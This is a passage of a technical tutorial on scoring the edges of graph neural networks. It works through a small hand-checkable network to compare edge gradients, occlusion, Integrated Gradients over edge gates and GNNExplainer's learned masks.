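# Scoring the edges of a graph neural network: Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and relevance propagation

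## What a score on an edge means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as atoms or people, and a set of edges, such as chemical bonds or friendships, that each join two nodes. GNNs help to discover antibiotics, estimate travel times in Google Maps and choose recommendations on Pinterest (Veličković, 2023, *Everything is Connected*). An edge attribution gives each edge a numerical score for its part in a single prediction of a trained GNN. A chemist might use one to see which bonds led a network to label a molecule toxic.

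Several methods score edges, and on the same network they can disagree about the size or even the sign of an edge's part in the prediction. Much of the disagreement comes from how GNNs use edges, and the rest arises because "part in the prediction" can mean more than one thing.

### Message passing

A GNN starts with one vector per node, the node's features. For an atom these might encode the element and its charge. Each layer then updates every node's vector in the same way. Every neighbour u of a node v sends v a message, which is a vector computed from u's current vector and sometimes also from v's vector and from features of the edge. Node v combines the incoming messages with an operation that ignores their order, usually a sum. An update function then turns the result, together with v's old vector, into v's new vector. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing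 for Quantum Chemistry*, put this into two equations and showed that at least eight earlier models fit them:

$$m_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)} M(h_v,h_u,e_{uv}),\qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of v's neighbours, $h$ is a node's vector, $e_{uv}$ is the edge's features, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. Each layer carries information one step along the graph, so after k layers a node's vector reflects everything within k steps of it. A classifier uses a node's final vector to make a prediction about that node. For predictions about the whole graph, a readout first merges all the final vectors, for instance by adding them.

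Most of the layers that appear in work on edge scores are special cases in which the message is the sender's vector times a matrix and a coefficient:

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}} c_{uv}\,W^{(l)}h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

The sum includes v itself, so that a node can keep some of its own information. The three best-known layers differ mainly in the coefficient $c_{uv}$.

| Layer | Coefficient for a neighbour u | Coefficient for v itself | What follows the sum |
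|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (graph convolutional network) | $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ | $1/d_v$ | a simple nonlinear function |
| GIN (graph isomorphism network) | 1 | $1+\varepsilon$ | a small neural network (W is the identity) |
| GAT (graph attention network) | $\alpha_{uv}$, learned | $\alpha_{vv}$, learned | a simple nonlinear function |

*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the GCN. Its $d$ is a node's degree (the number of its neighbours) plus one for the node itself. A message from a node with one neighbour to a node with three therefore has the coefficient $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 4}$, about 0.35, whatever the two nodes contain. The normalization keeps the vectors of well-connected nodes from becoming disproportionately large.

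GIN drops the normalization because a sum can distinguish one neighbour from two identical ones and an average cannot, as Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. In the attention layer of *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), a small learned function takes the vectors of both nodes and returns a raw value for the pair. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the raw values in v's neighbourhood into positive coefficients that add up to 1.

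*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) points out that convolution is a special case of attention, because an attention function can act as a look-up table of fixed coefficients, and that both are special cases of message passing. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), a guide for physicists, still sorts layers into these three families.

Attention coefficients are poor edge scores, although the network already computes one per edge and Veličković and colleagues hoped they would help with interpretation. As *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) points out, an edge's coefficient is the same whichever node's prediction one wants to explain, yet the edge may be essential to one node's label and irrelevant to another's. A coefficient also leaves out the message that it multiplies. In a GIN, for example, every neighbour's coefficient is 1, which doesn't mean that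 all edges matter equally.

### Arcs and the computation graph

Messages have a direction, so an implementation usually splits an undirected edge between u and v into two arcs, u→v and v→u. An attribution method may give the two arcs different scores, and the simplest way to get a single score for the edge is to add them. If the scores are not combined, a ranking lists arcs instead of edges and has twice as many entries.

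Few of the arcs in a large graph bear on any one prediction. For a node v and a network with L layers, only messages that can reach v in L steps or fewer count. The nodes and arcs along which they travel form v's computation graph, and Ying and colleagues built their method on the observation that this graph and its features fully determine the prediction. (In a GCN there is a small leak, since an arc just outside the computation graph can still change the degree of a node inside it.)

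*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed version of the graph, with a separate copy of each node for every layer. For an arc from u to v, the copy of u before layer 1 connects to the copy of v after layer 1, and so on up to the output. Unlike the ordinary graph, this version shows that the same arc can occur in several layers and have a different effect in each. A score for the arc has to combine all these occurrences into one number.

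### Two senses of "edge-level"

GNN tasks come in three kinds. A node-level task is to predict something about each node, such as the function of a protein in a network of interacting proteins. A graph-level task is to predict something about the whole graph, such as the solubility of the molecule it represents. An edge-level task is to predict something about a pair of nodes, such as the class of their edge or, in link prediction, whether an edge exists between them.

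In the literature, an "edge-level" task is one where the network makes predictions about edges, but an "edge-level" explanation is one that assigns scores to edges. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) scores edges to explain networks that classify nodes and molecules. Any combination of what is scored and what is predicted is possible. An evaluation procedure in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) takes the edge scores and the target of the prediction as separate inputs, and the target can be a node or a pair of nodes.

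An edge score is a number assigned to an edge or arc for one trained network, one input graph and one output. The output must be a single number. For a classifier, it is often the logit of the predicted class, which is the raw value the network computes before converting values into probabilities. If removing edges makes the network predict another class, researchers usually keep tracking the class it predicted originally.

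### A network small enough to check by hand

This example uses a graph with six nodes, a, b, c, d, e and v, and five arcs: c→a, d→a, e→b, a→v and b→v. The features are c = (3, 0), d = (0, 1) and e = (1, 0), with zeros for a, b and v. The network has two layers with sum aggregation, no biases and no self-loops, so a node's new vector depends only on its incoming messages. The first layer has the weights (1, −1), so each message is the sender's first feature minus its second. The layer sums the messages at each node and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer has the weight 1, and its output at v is the prediction.

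In the first layer, node a receives 3 from c and −1 from d, so its value is ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. Node b receives 1 from e, so its value is 1. In the second layer, v receives 2 from a and 1 from b, so the output is 3.

To ask about edges, give each arc a weight $\omega$ that multiplies its message. In an unweighted graph all these weights are 1, and turning one down towards 0 makes the arc partly present; a multiplier used in this way is an edge gate. The output as a function of the weights is

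$$f=\omega_{av}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\omega_{ca}-\omega_{da})+\omega_{bv}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\omega_{eb})$$

Each arc contributes in only one layer here. The arc a→v is also present in the first layer, but it carries nothing there because a's features are zero.

### Edge gradient and occlusion

The edge gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to an edge's weight. Multiplying it by the weight gives the edge version of gradient times input, a common score for ordinary inputs. Occlusion, a cruder method that needs no derivatives, means removing the edge, running the network again and recording how far the output falls.

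| Arc | Gradient times weight | Output without the arc | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| d→a | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| e→b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| a→v | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b→v | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | | 5 |

Both methods correctly give d→a a negative score, because the message from d lowers the output. They differ only on c→a. When that arc's weight is 1, reducing it slightly lowers the output at a rate of 3. The sum at a is $3\omega_{ca}-1$, which reaches zero when the weight is 1/3. Below that, the ReLU returns zero and reducing the weight further has no effect. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the output by 3 × 2/3 = 2 in total.

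In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write occlusion in general as the input times its average gradient as that input goes from zero to its actual value and the others stay fixed. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual value. The two agree where the slope is constant, as they do for the other four arcs. Without the ReLU, they would also agree on c→a, because occluding that arc would lower node a to −1 and the output by 3, to 0.

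He, Rafiey and colleagues proved the general version for GNNs without nonlinear functions, provided that each layer's copy of an arc gets its own score. This condition is needed because a message can cross the same arc in both layers of a linear network, in which case the output contains $\omega^2$. The derivative of that term at 1 is 2, but removing the arc reduces the term by only 1.

A ReLU can also make the gradient zero for an arc that affects the output. If d's features change to (0, 4), node a receives 3 − 4, its ReLU returns 0, and the output is 1. The gradient for d→a is zero because a slightly weaker message from d would still leave the sum at a below zero. Yet removing the arc raises the output from 1 to 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made this a central objection to plain gradients. A function can rise from 0 to 1 and then go flat, so its gradient at the actual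 input is 0 even though the input caused the entire rise.

Occlusion has its own costs. It needs one run of the network per edge, and Kasanishi and colleagues measured an average of 704.6 seconds on a graph of Amazon products. Their comparison does not settle which approach is better. On molecules whose label depends on a benzene ring, the top-scored edges under one-by-one removal recovered 90% of the ring's edges, against 62% for a gradient score. On a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped patterns the gradient score led, with 91% against 80%. (Their gradient score sums derivatives with respect to the messages and does not multiply by the messages themselves, so it is a relative of the edge gradient and not the same quantity.)

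### Why the scores add up to 6

The small network outputs 3, but its gradient-times-weight scores add up to 6. The scores on the arcs into a and b sum to 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and those on the arcs into v sum to 2 + 1 = 3. Every path to v crosses one arc in each layer, so each layer's scores account for the whole output, and adding the two layers together counts it twice. He, Rafiey and colleagues showed that each layer's scores sum to the output in linear networks. Their result carries over to this example because both ReLUs are on, so the network behaves linearly near its actual weights. In a five-layer network of the same kind, the scores would add up to five times the output.

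*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle et al., 2020) traces the effect to the graph entering a GNN at every layer, whereas an image enters an ordinary network only at the first. The edge weights from successive layers are multiplied together, so near their actual values the output is a polynomial in the edge weights. Without biases, its degree is the number of layers. In the example, scaling all five weights by t gives an output of $3t^2$. Its derivative at t = 1 is 6, which by the chain rule equals the sum of gradient times weight over the edges.

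Dividing every score by 2 would correct the total in this case, but not in a network with biases, where the output combines terms of different degree. Completeness, the guarantee that the scores add up to the right total, has to be designed into a method.

The occlusion total of 5 has no such simple explanation. Cutting either c→a or a→v lowers the output by 2, but cutting both also lowers it by 2, because they lie on the same route and either cut blocks it.

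### What question the number answers

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to a question about the model. At least four such questions are in use, and people often conflate them.

An edge's sensitivity is how fast the output would change if the edge were made slightly weaker. Its share of the output is how much of the 3 to credit to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. Suppose that capital in ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, and that someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar would add $10 if put into the second and $1.05 if put into the first, but the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. The distinction is easy to miss on an unweighted graph, because every weight is 1 and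 the gradient therefore equals gradient times weight.

A toy experiment in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) shows how sensitivity can miss what a person wants to know. Sick nodes infect their neighbours, and a network predicts which nodes will be sick one step later. For a newly infected node, sensitivity analysis put high relevance on the node itself. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since a node that starts out sicker ends up sicker, but most people would want to know which neighbour infected the node.

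The remaining two questions, necessity and sufficiency, come from logic, and *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) builds its evaluation on them. A set of edges is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the prediction survives when only that set remains. Occlusion is a test of necessity for one edge at a time. (In a GCN or an attention layer even "without it" is ambiguous, because deleting an edge can change the coefficients of the edges that stay.)

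A set of arcs can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the small network's answer is "yes" whenever its output is above zero. The arcs c→a and a→v alone give an output of 3, and the arcs e→b and b→v alone give 1, so each pair is sufficient. Neither pair is necessary, because the other still gives a "yes" without it. No single arc is necessary either, because removing one leaves an output of at least 1. No single arc is sufficient, because a message needs two arcs to reach v.

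One number per edge cannot capture all of this at once. Ancona and colleagues proved a version of this for gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods that propagate scores backwards. They showed that the scores of a group of inputs add up to the change in output when the group is removed, for groups of every size, only if the model behaves linearly. A GNN with two or more layers is generally not linear in its edge weights, even without ReLUs, because the weights along a route are multiplied together. In the small network, c→a and a→v together contribute 2 to the output, but neither contributes anything alone, so giving each edge its own score requires choosing how to split the 2.

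## Integrated Gradients over edge weights

In the small network, gradient times weight gives scores that add up to 6, although the output is 3. Integrated Gradients (IG) corrects the total by averaging the gradient over many versions of the input instead of using the gradient at a single input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* for inputs such as pixels and words. It also works for edges if each edge has a weight that can vary.

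IG needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of whatever one is scoring. For images it might be a black picture. If x is the actual input, x′ the baseline and F the output, the score of input i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves.

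### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because no experiment they could think of separated a faulty attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test input. IG has these properties:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero.
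- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness follows from the chain rule. The scores sum to the integral of dF/dt along the line, which is the difference between the outputs at its two ends.

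Plain gradients fail the sensitivity axiom where a function has flattened out, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2. With a baseline of 0, IG gives x a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value backwards through a network by fixed rules, fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function but receive different scores from this method.

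### Features or edges

A GNN takes both node features and a graph as input, and IG can integrate over either. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) holds the graph fixed and raises a node's features from zero to their actual values in 50 steps. It then averages the sizes of the scores over ten varied nodes per class to see which features the network relies on. In 11 tests, Sahoo and Mishra planted an artificial feature that tracked one class and retrained the network. The planted feature ranked among the top three for that class in all 11.

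Integrating over features scores nodes rather than edges. In the small network, node c gets 3, d gets −1 and e gets 1, but the arcs a→v and b→v get no scores. If d also had an arc to b, d's single score would combine its contributions along both routes.

Some networks have features on edges or on pairs of nodes. IG can score these features, which comes closer to scoring the edges themselves. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, with features for every atom and every pair of atoms. For one molecule, the bonded pairs accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, they noticed that several atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led them to find a flaw in the architecture. But setting a bond's features to zero does not remove the edge, because a message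 from the neighbouring atom can still pass along it. Standard GCNs and GINs have no edge features.

An edge gate solves both problems. It belongs to one arc, and at zero it blocks the arc's message. With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1 for every gate, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_e=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_e}(t,\dots,t)\,dt,\qquad \sum_e\mathrm{IG}_e=f(1,\dots,1)-f(0,\dots,0)$$

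### The procedure

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps:

1. Fix the output to explain, such as the logit of the predicted class.
2. Multiply each arc's message by a gate. (In a GCN or an attention layer, a gate placed before the normalization gives different scores.)
3. For k = 1, 2, …, m, set all gates to k/m, run the network and backpropagate once. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all gates.
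4. Average the m derivatives of each gate. Since the gate travels a distance of 1, this average is the arc's score.
5. Compare the sum of the scores with f(1, …, 1) − f(0, …, 0), and increase m if they are too far apart.

Adding the scores of an undirected edge's two arcs leaves the total unchanged.

In the small network, setting all gates to t gives an output of 3t². The derivatives with respect to the gates on c→a, d→a, e→b, a→v and b→v are 3t, −t, t, 2t and t. Averaging these over t from 0 to 1 gives scores of 1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The scores sum to 3, the output with all gates open, because the output is zero when all gates are closed.

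With a finite number of steps m, the total is slightly too high. Ten steps give 3.3 and a hundred give 3.03. A single step uses only the gradient at the actual weights, so it is the same as gradient times weight and gives 6.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. GNNs can need more. Di Mauro and colleagues started with 100 steps, or 400 for attention networks, and doubled the number until the error fell below 5%, which took 6,400 steps for some models. Even then, individual scores may be inaccurate, because errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

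The procedure can also explain why a network gives different outputs for two samples, such as a diseased and a healthy one. The GSNN software library's *Explainers* documentation describes a version that keeps both samples fixed and integrates over edge masks. If the quantity explained is the signed difference between the two outputs, each edge's score is its score for one sample minus its score for the other, because Integrated Gradients is linear.

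### How a walk shares its contribution

The scores have a simple interpretation in terms of walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information travels from an input node to the output. In a network without nonlinear functions, the output is a sum over walks, and each walk contributes a fixed number c times the gates that it crosses. Suppose a walk crosses k gated arcs. When all gates equal t, it contributes $ct^k$, and the derivative with respect to any one of its gates is $ct^{k-1}$. The walk therefore adds

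$$\int_0^1 c\,t^{k-1}\,dt=\frac{c}{k}$$

to the score of each arc it crosses. An arc that the walk crosses twice gets this amount twice. Nothing changes if each layer has its own gate for the arc, provided that one adds the results.

The rule also holds for a ReLU network if no ReLU switches on or off along the path, since each ReLU then multiplies its input by a constant 1 or 0. In the small network, the walks from c, d and e contribute 3, −1 and 1, and Integrated Gradients splits each contribution equally between the walk's two arcs. The arc a→v gets half of 3 plus half of −1, which is 1.

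*GOAt* (2024) starts from this equal split. It writes the output as a sum of products of edge entries, and a term such as 10 times three edge entries gives each edge 10/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, for smooth functions with convergent Taylor series, IG is the only attribution method that divides products as IG does and satisfies a continuity condition.

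In any sum-aggregation network without biases or ungated self-connections, each ReLU stays either on or off along the whole path. This is because turning all the gates down together multiplies each ReLU's input by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign. Every walk crosses one arc per layer, so in a network with L layers, IG equals gradient times weight, divided by L.

In such a network IG corrects the total but can miss the same arcs as the gradient. In the earlier variant where d's features are (0, 4), the ReLU at node a is off for every t, so IG scores d→a at zero, just as the gradient does, although removing the arc raises the output by 3. This does not violate sensitivity, because the axiom covers a baseline that differs from the actual graph in one gate, and this baseline differs in all five. With a baseline that closes only the gate of d→a, IG would give −3, the same as occlusion.

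### Whether long paths lose out

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, object to applying IG to gates in networks with several layers. Information from a distant node has to pass through several gates, and when these are partly open, the ones in the upper layers weaken the gradient that reaches the lower ones. They conclude that IG systematically underestimates long-distance paths. Their own method, GraphMask, learns which messages a network doesn't need.

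The 1/k rule shows that this is not true of whole walks in a linear network, because a walk's arcs together receive c however long the walk is. Arcs in lower layers also receive no less than those in higher layers, since the derivative is $ct^{k-1}$ for every arc on the walk. Half-open gates in higher layers weaken the gradient that reaches the lower gates by as much as half-open gates in lower layers weaken the message that reaches the higher ones.

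The objection holds for single edges, because IG tends to rank those on long routes lower than occlusion would. Suppose that one route to the output crosses one edge, another crosses three, and each route contributes 6. IG assigns 6 to the single edge and 2 to each of the other three, although removing any of the four lowers the output by 6.

If the network saturates, a whole route can also receive less credit than another that contributes equally. Suppose that a one-edge route and a three-edge route each supply 1, and that the output is their sum capped at 1. With all gates at t, they supply t and t³, and the sum reaches the cap at t ≈ 0.68. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, so the short route receives 0.68 of the credit and the long one 0.32, although either alone would bring the output to 1.

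A threshold has the reverse effect. If the output is the part of the sum above 1, the gradient is zero until t ≈ 0.68, and the long route gets 0.68 of the credit. The bias depends on the network, so "systematically" is too strong. Explaining a logit instead of a probability at least avoids saturation in the final softmax.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues support their objection with an experiment on a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of people, places and things across documents. They compared each layer's share of the IG scores with the network's accuracy after removing all the layer's messages. The full network's accuracy was 59.0%.

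| Layer | Share of IG score | Accuracy without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 11.3% | 33.1% |
| Middle | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| Top | 55.7% | 52.0% |

The layer with the least credit is the one whose removal harms the network most. Path length alone can't explain this, because if every walk crossed one arc per layer and no ReLU switched on or off, the signed scores in each layer would have the same total.

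One possible cause is that a node can also pass on its own features, so some information enters above the bottom layer. Suppose node a in the small network adds 1 of its own to its sum, and no gate applies to this addition. The output rises to 4 and the score of a→v rises from 1 to 2, while the scores in the first layer stay the same. The scores in the second layer now add up to 2.5 of the 4. This is correct, because the extra 1 crosses only a→v.

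A top-heavy distribution of credit therefore doesn't prove an error, and the drop in accuracy from removing a layer measures how much the model needs that layer, which is different from the layer's share of the output. Still, the bottom layer gets 11% of the credit, and removing it lowers accuracy by 26 points, which is a good reason not to compare IG scores between layers.

IG did much better on a task with no long paths. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a one-layer network on star-shaped graphs with coloured edges to predict whether one given colour was more common than another, so only edges of those two colours matter. IG identified these edges with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 90.8%, compared with 99.4% for GraphMask and 28.7% for GNNExplainer. Most of IG's remaining errors arose because the size of its scores varied so much with the number of edges that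 no single threshold suited every graph.

### The empty graph as a baseline

Closing all the gates isolates every node, so the network can use only a node's own features to make a prediction about it, or the collection of all nodes to make a prediction about the whole graph. The output may not be zero. If a network classifies a molecule as toxic mainly because of its atoms, closing the gates changes the output little, so the bond scores add up to a small number. This sum fairly reflects the bonds' contribution but doesn't account for the whole prediction.

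Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero and which contains no signal. The second condition is needed because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant" while still containing signal. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular networks, justifies its baseline by checking that, with all node and edge features set to zero, each of its 14 networks predicts that the pattern it looks for is absent. A similar check for edge gates is to run the network once with all of them closed.

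Closing gates can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that a GNN trained on graphs where every node has many neighbours may become unstable when nodes have few. GraphMask therefore replaces a dropped message with a learned vector instead of zero. *NICE* (2026) starts from corrupted messages and integrates as it partly restores them.

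Another problem is that intermediate gate values may not represent meaningful edges. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a straight line from zero features to the actual ones is ill-defined in a discrete graph, and instead accumulates gradients along shortest paths between nodes. For gates the line is well defined because they are numbers, but whether a partly present edge means anything depends on the data. In a road network weighted by capacity, 0.5 may be an ordinary value. A GNN trained on unweighted molecules, however, has never received a chemical bond at half strength. Because IG moves all the gates together, the midpoint of the path is the whole graph with every message at half strength, not a graph with half its edges.

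Implementation invariance is a weaker guarantee here than it seems, because IG scores depend on the network's behaviour at fractional edge weights, which training on unweighted graphs does not directly constrain. For example, suppose one network computes $\omega_1\omega_2$ and another computes $\omega_1^2\omega_2$. They agree whenever each edge is fully present or fully absent, so no experiment on unweighted graphs can distinguish them. Yet IG gives the two edges 1/2 each in the first network, and 2/3 and 1/3 in the second.

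The Shapley value, another way of dividing credit, avoids fractional gates by switching the edges on one at a time and averaging each edge's effect over all possible orders. But n edges have n! orders, and many of the partial graphs may be as unlike the training data as graphs with fractional gates.

### What completeness leaves open

Completeness gives the scores a unit and their signs a meaning, but it does not determine the individual scores. Any smooth path from closed to open gates gives scores with the correct total. In the small network, one could open the second layer's gates before the first layer's, or the reverse.

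| Arc | All gates together (IG) | Second layer first | First layer first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c→a | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.17 |
| d→a | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| e→b | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a→v | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.17 |
| b→v | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Opening a gate has no effect while the rest of the route is closed, so the layer that opens last receives all the attribution. The top-scored edge is c→a in one order and a→v in the other, and the two tie under the Shapley value. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore warn that completeness does not guarantee that individual edge scores or their ranking are correct.

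The argument for the straight line is symmetry. If two inputs have equal values and swapping them never changes the output, they should get equal scores. The arcs e→b and b→v are such a pair, but opening the network layer by layer treats them unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only path method that always preserves this symmetry.

Later work found gaps in the argument. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) restates the original claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe counterexamples to both main steps behind them. They recover a uniqueness result for paths on which no input reverses direction by also requiring that scores not depend on an input's units. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes, even the corrected proofs fix the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. The Shapley value, which averages over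 many paths, also respects the symmetry.

In some GNNs, IG is undefined along the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show this for the maximum of two inputs that rise together from 0 to 1, because the inputs are tied at every point and the maximum has no derivative at a tie. The same happens in a GNN that takes the maximum over incoming messages if two neighbours send identical messages, since their gates are always equal. The scores then depend on how the software handles ties.

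### Exact integrals in polynomial networks

IG is a version of the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to divide the cost of a joint project. Each participant pays the average marginal cost of their demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero. For most neural networks, the integral has no usable formula, so IG approximates it.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, change the network so that the integral can be computed exactly. Their framework, APEX, uses PolyGIN, a GIN-like network that replaces the ReLU in each block with $z+\theta z^2$, where θ is learned, and the usual normalization with a learned rescaling. The logit is then a polynomial in the node features. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so after L blocks the degree is at most $2^L$, and the gradient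 along the path has degree at most $2^L-1$.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which sets both the points and their weights, integrates polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly with m points. PolyGIN therefore needs $2^{L-1}$ points, which is 8 for the four blocks that Feng and colleagues used. With 8 points, the completeness error fell to rounding error. In the small network, the derivatives are linear in t, so the gradient at the single point t = 1/2 gives the exact IG scores.

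PolyGIN, which is restricted to polynomials, scored less than one percentage point below an ordinary GIN on four datasets and slightly above it on the fifth. But the method can't explain an existing network with ReLUs or attention, and the number of points doubles with each block, reaching 512 for ten blocks.

APEX scores node features and adds those scores up for each node, but it does not score edges. The same idea would work for edge gates with a few more points. Each block would multiply messages by a gate, which raises the degree by one, and then double the degree. Four blocks would give degrees of 2, 6, 14 and 30, so the gradient would have degree 29 at most and 15 points would be enough.

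Feng and colleagues report that APEX has higher fidelity than the methods they compared it with, meaning that its top-scored nodes did more to change or preserve the prediction. Ordinary IG had almost identical fidelity when they ran it on the same polynomial networks, so the exact integral does not explain the higher fidelity, though it did require fewer evaluations.

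## GNNExplainer and learned edge masks

Integrated Gradients divides the output among the edges, while GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. Each edge gets a gate between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together until the network gives its original prediction a high probability with most gates near 0. The final gate values, called the edge mask, are the edges' scores. The method works for predictions about nodes, whole graphs and links, and for a link it learns one mask for each endpoint.

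### From mutual information to a mask

The derivation starts from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Ying and colleagues want the subgraph $G_S$ that reveals the most about the prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y,G_S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has probability 1. The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant. Maximizing the mutual information therefore means minimizing the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only $G_S$. A limit on the size of $G_S$ keeps the explanation compact.

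Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but tiny graphs, because n edges have $2^n$ subsets. Ying and colleagues therefore give each edge its own probability of being present and minimize the average uncertainty over random subgraphs. That average also has $2^n$ terms, so they replace it with the uncertainty for a single graph, the average one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid G=G_S)\big]\ \longrightarrow\ H\big(Y\mid G=\mathbb{E}[G_S]\big)$$

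The average graph's adjacency matrix gives each edge a weight equal to its probability, where an ordinary adjacency matrix has a 1.

The justification for the replacement is Jensen's inequality, which compares a function's average value with its value at the average input. It requires the uncertainty to be convex in the edge weights, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that in neural networks it is not. The small network from the earlier sections is a counterexample. Let a sigmoid turn its output into the probability of "yes", and let the loss be minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose that c→a and a→v are both present half the time and both absent otherwise, with no other arcs. The output is then 3 or 0, and the average loss is 0.37. In the average graph both gates are at 0.5, so the output is 0.75 and the loss is 0.39, which is higher than the average loss and therefore impossible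 for a convex function.

Even if the function were convex, the new objective would be a lower bound on the old one, not the upper bound that Ying and colleagues claim, because a convex function's value at the average is at most the average of its values. Minimizing a lower bound does not guarantee that the old objective falls. The case for the method therefore rests on their empirical finding that gradient descent, with penalties added, often reached good explanations.

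The last change replaces entropy with cross-entropy for the predicted class. Entropy is low whenever the network is sure of anything, so a subgraph that made it sure of a different class would also count as a good explanation. The final objective is

$$\min_M\ -\log P\big(Y=\hat y\mid G=A\odot\sigma(M)\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, A is the adjacency matrix and M holds one unrestricted parameter per arc. The sigmoid σ turns each parameter into a gate, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The same run can learn a second mask for node features. When that mask hides a feature, it substitutes a random value from the data, because zero may itself be informative.

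### Penalties and the training loop

This objective doesn't close the gates of edges that have no effect on the prediction, so GNNExplainer adds two penalties. The size penalty is a coefficient times the sum of the gates. The entropy penalty is the average of $-m\log m-(1-m)\log(1-m)$ over all gates $m$. This expression is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the penalty pushes each gate towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

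PyTorch Geometric, a widely used GNN library, implements the edge mask as follows by default:

1. Draw a parameter for each arc from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, where N is the number of nodes. The gates then start near 0.5.
2. Multiply each message by its gate, run the network and compute the loss. From the second round on, add 0.005 times the sum of the gates and 1 times their average entropy.
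3. Backpropagate. In the first round only, note which arcs have a gradient of exactly zero. Those arcs get a final score of 0.
4. Update the parameters with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.01.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds in total and return the gates.

(The library applies the gates after a GCN's normalization, and Di Mauro and colleagues point out that applying them before it generally gives another ranking.)

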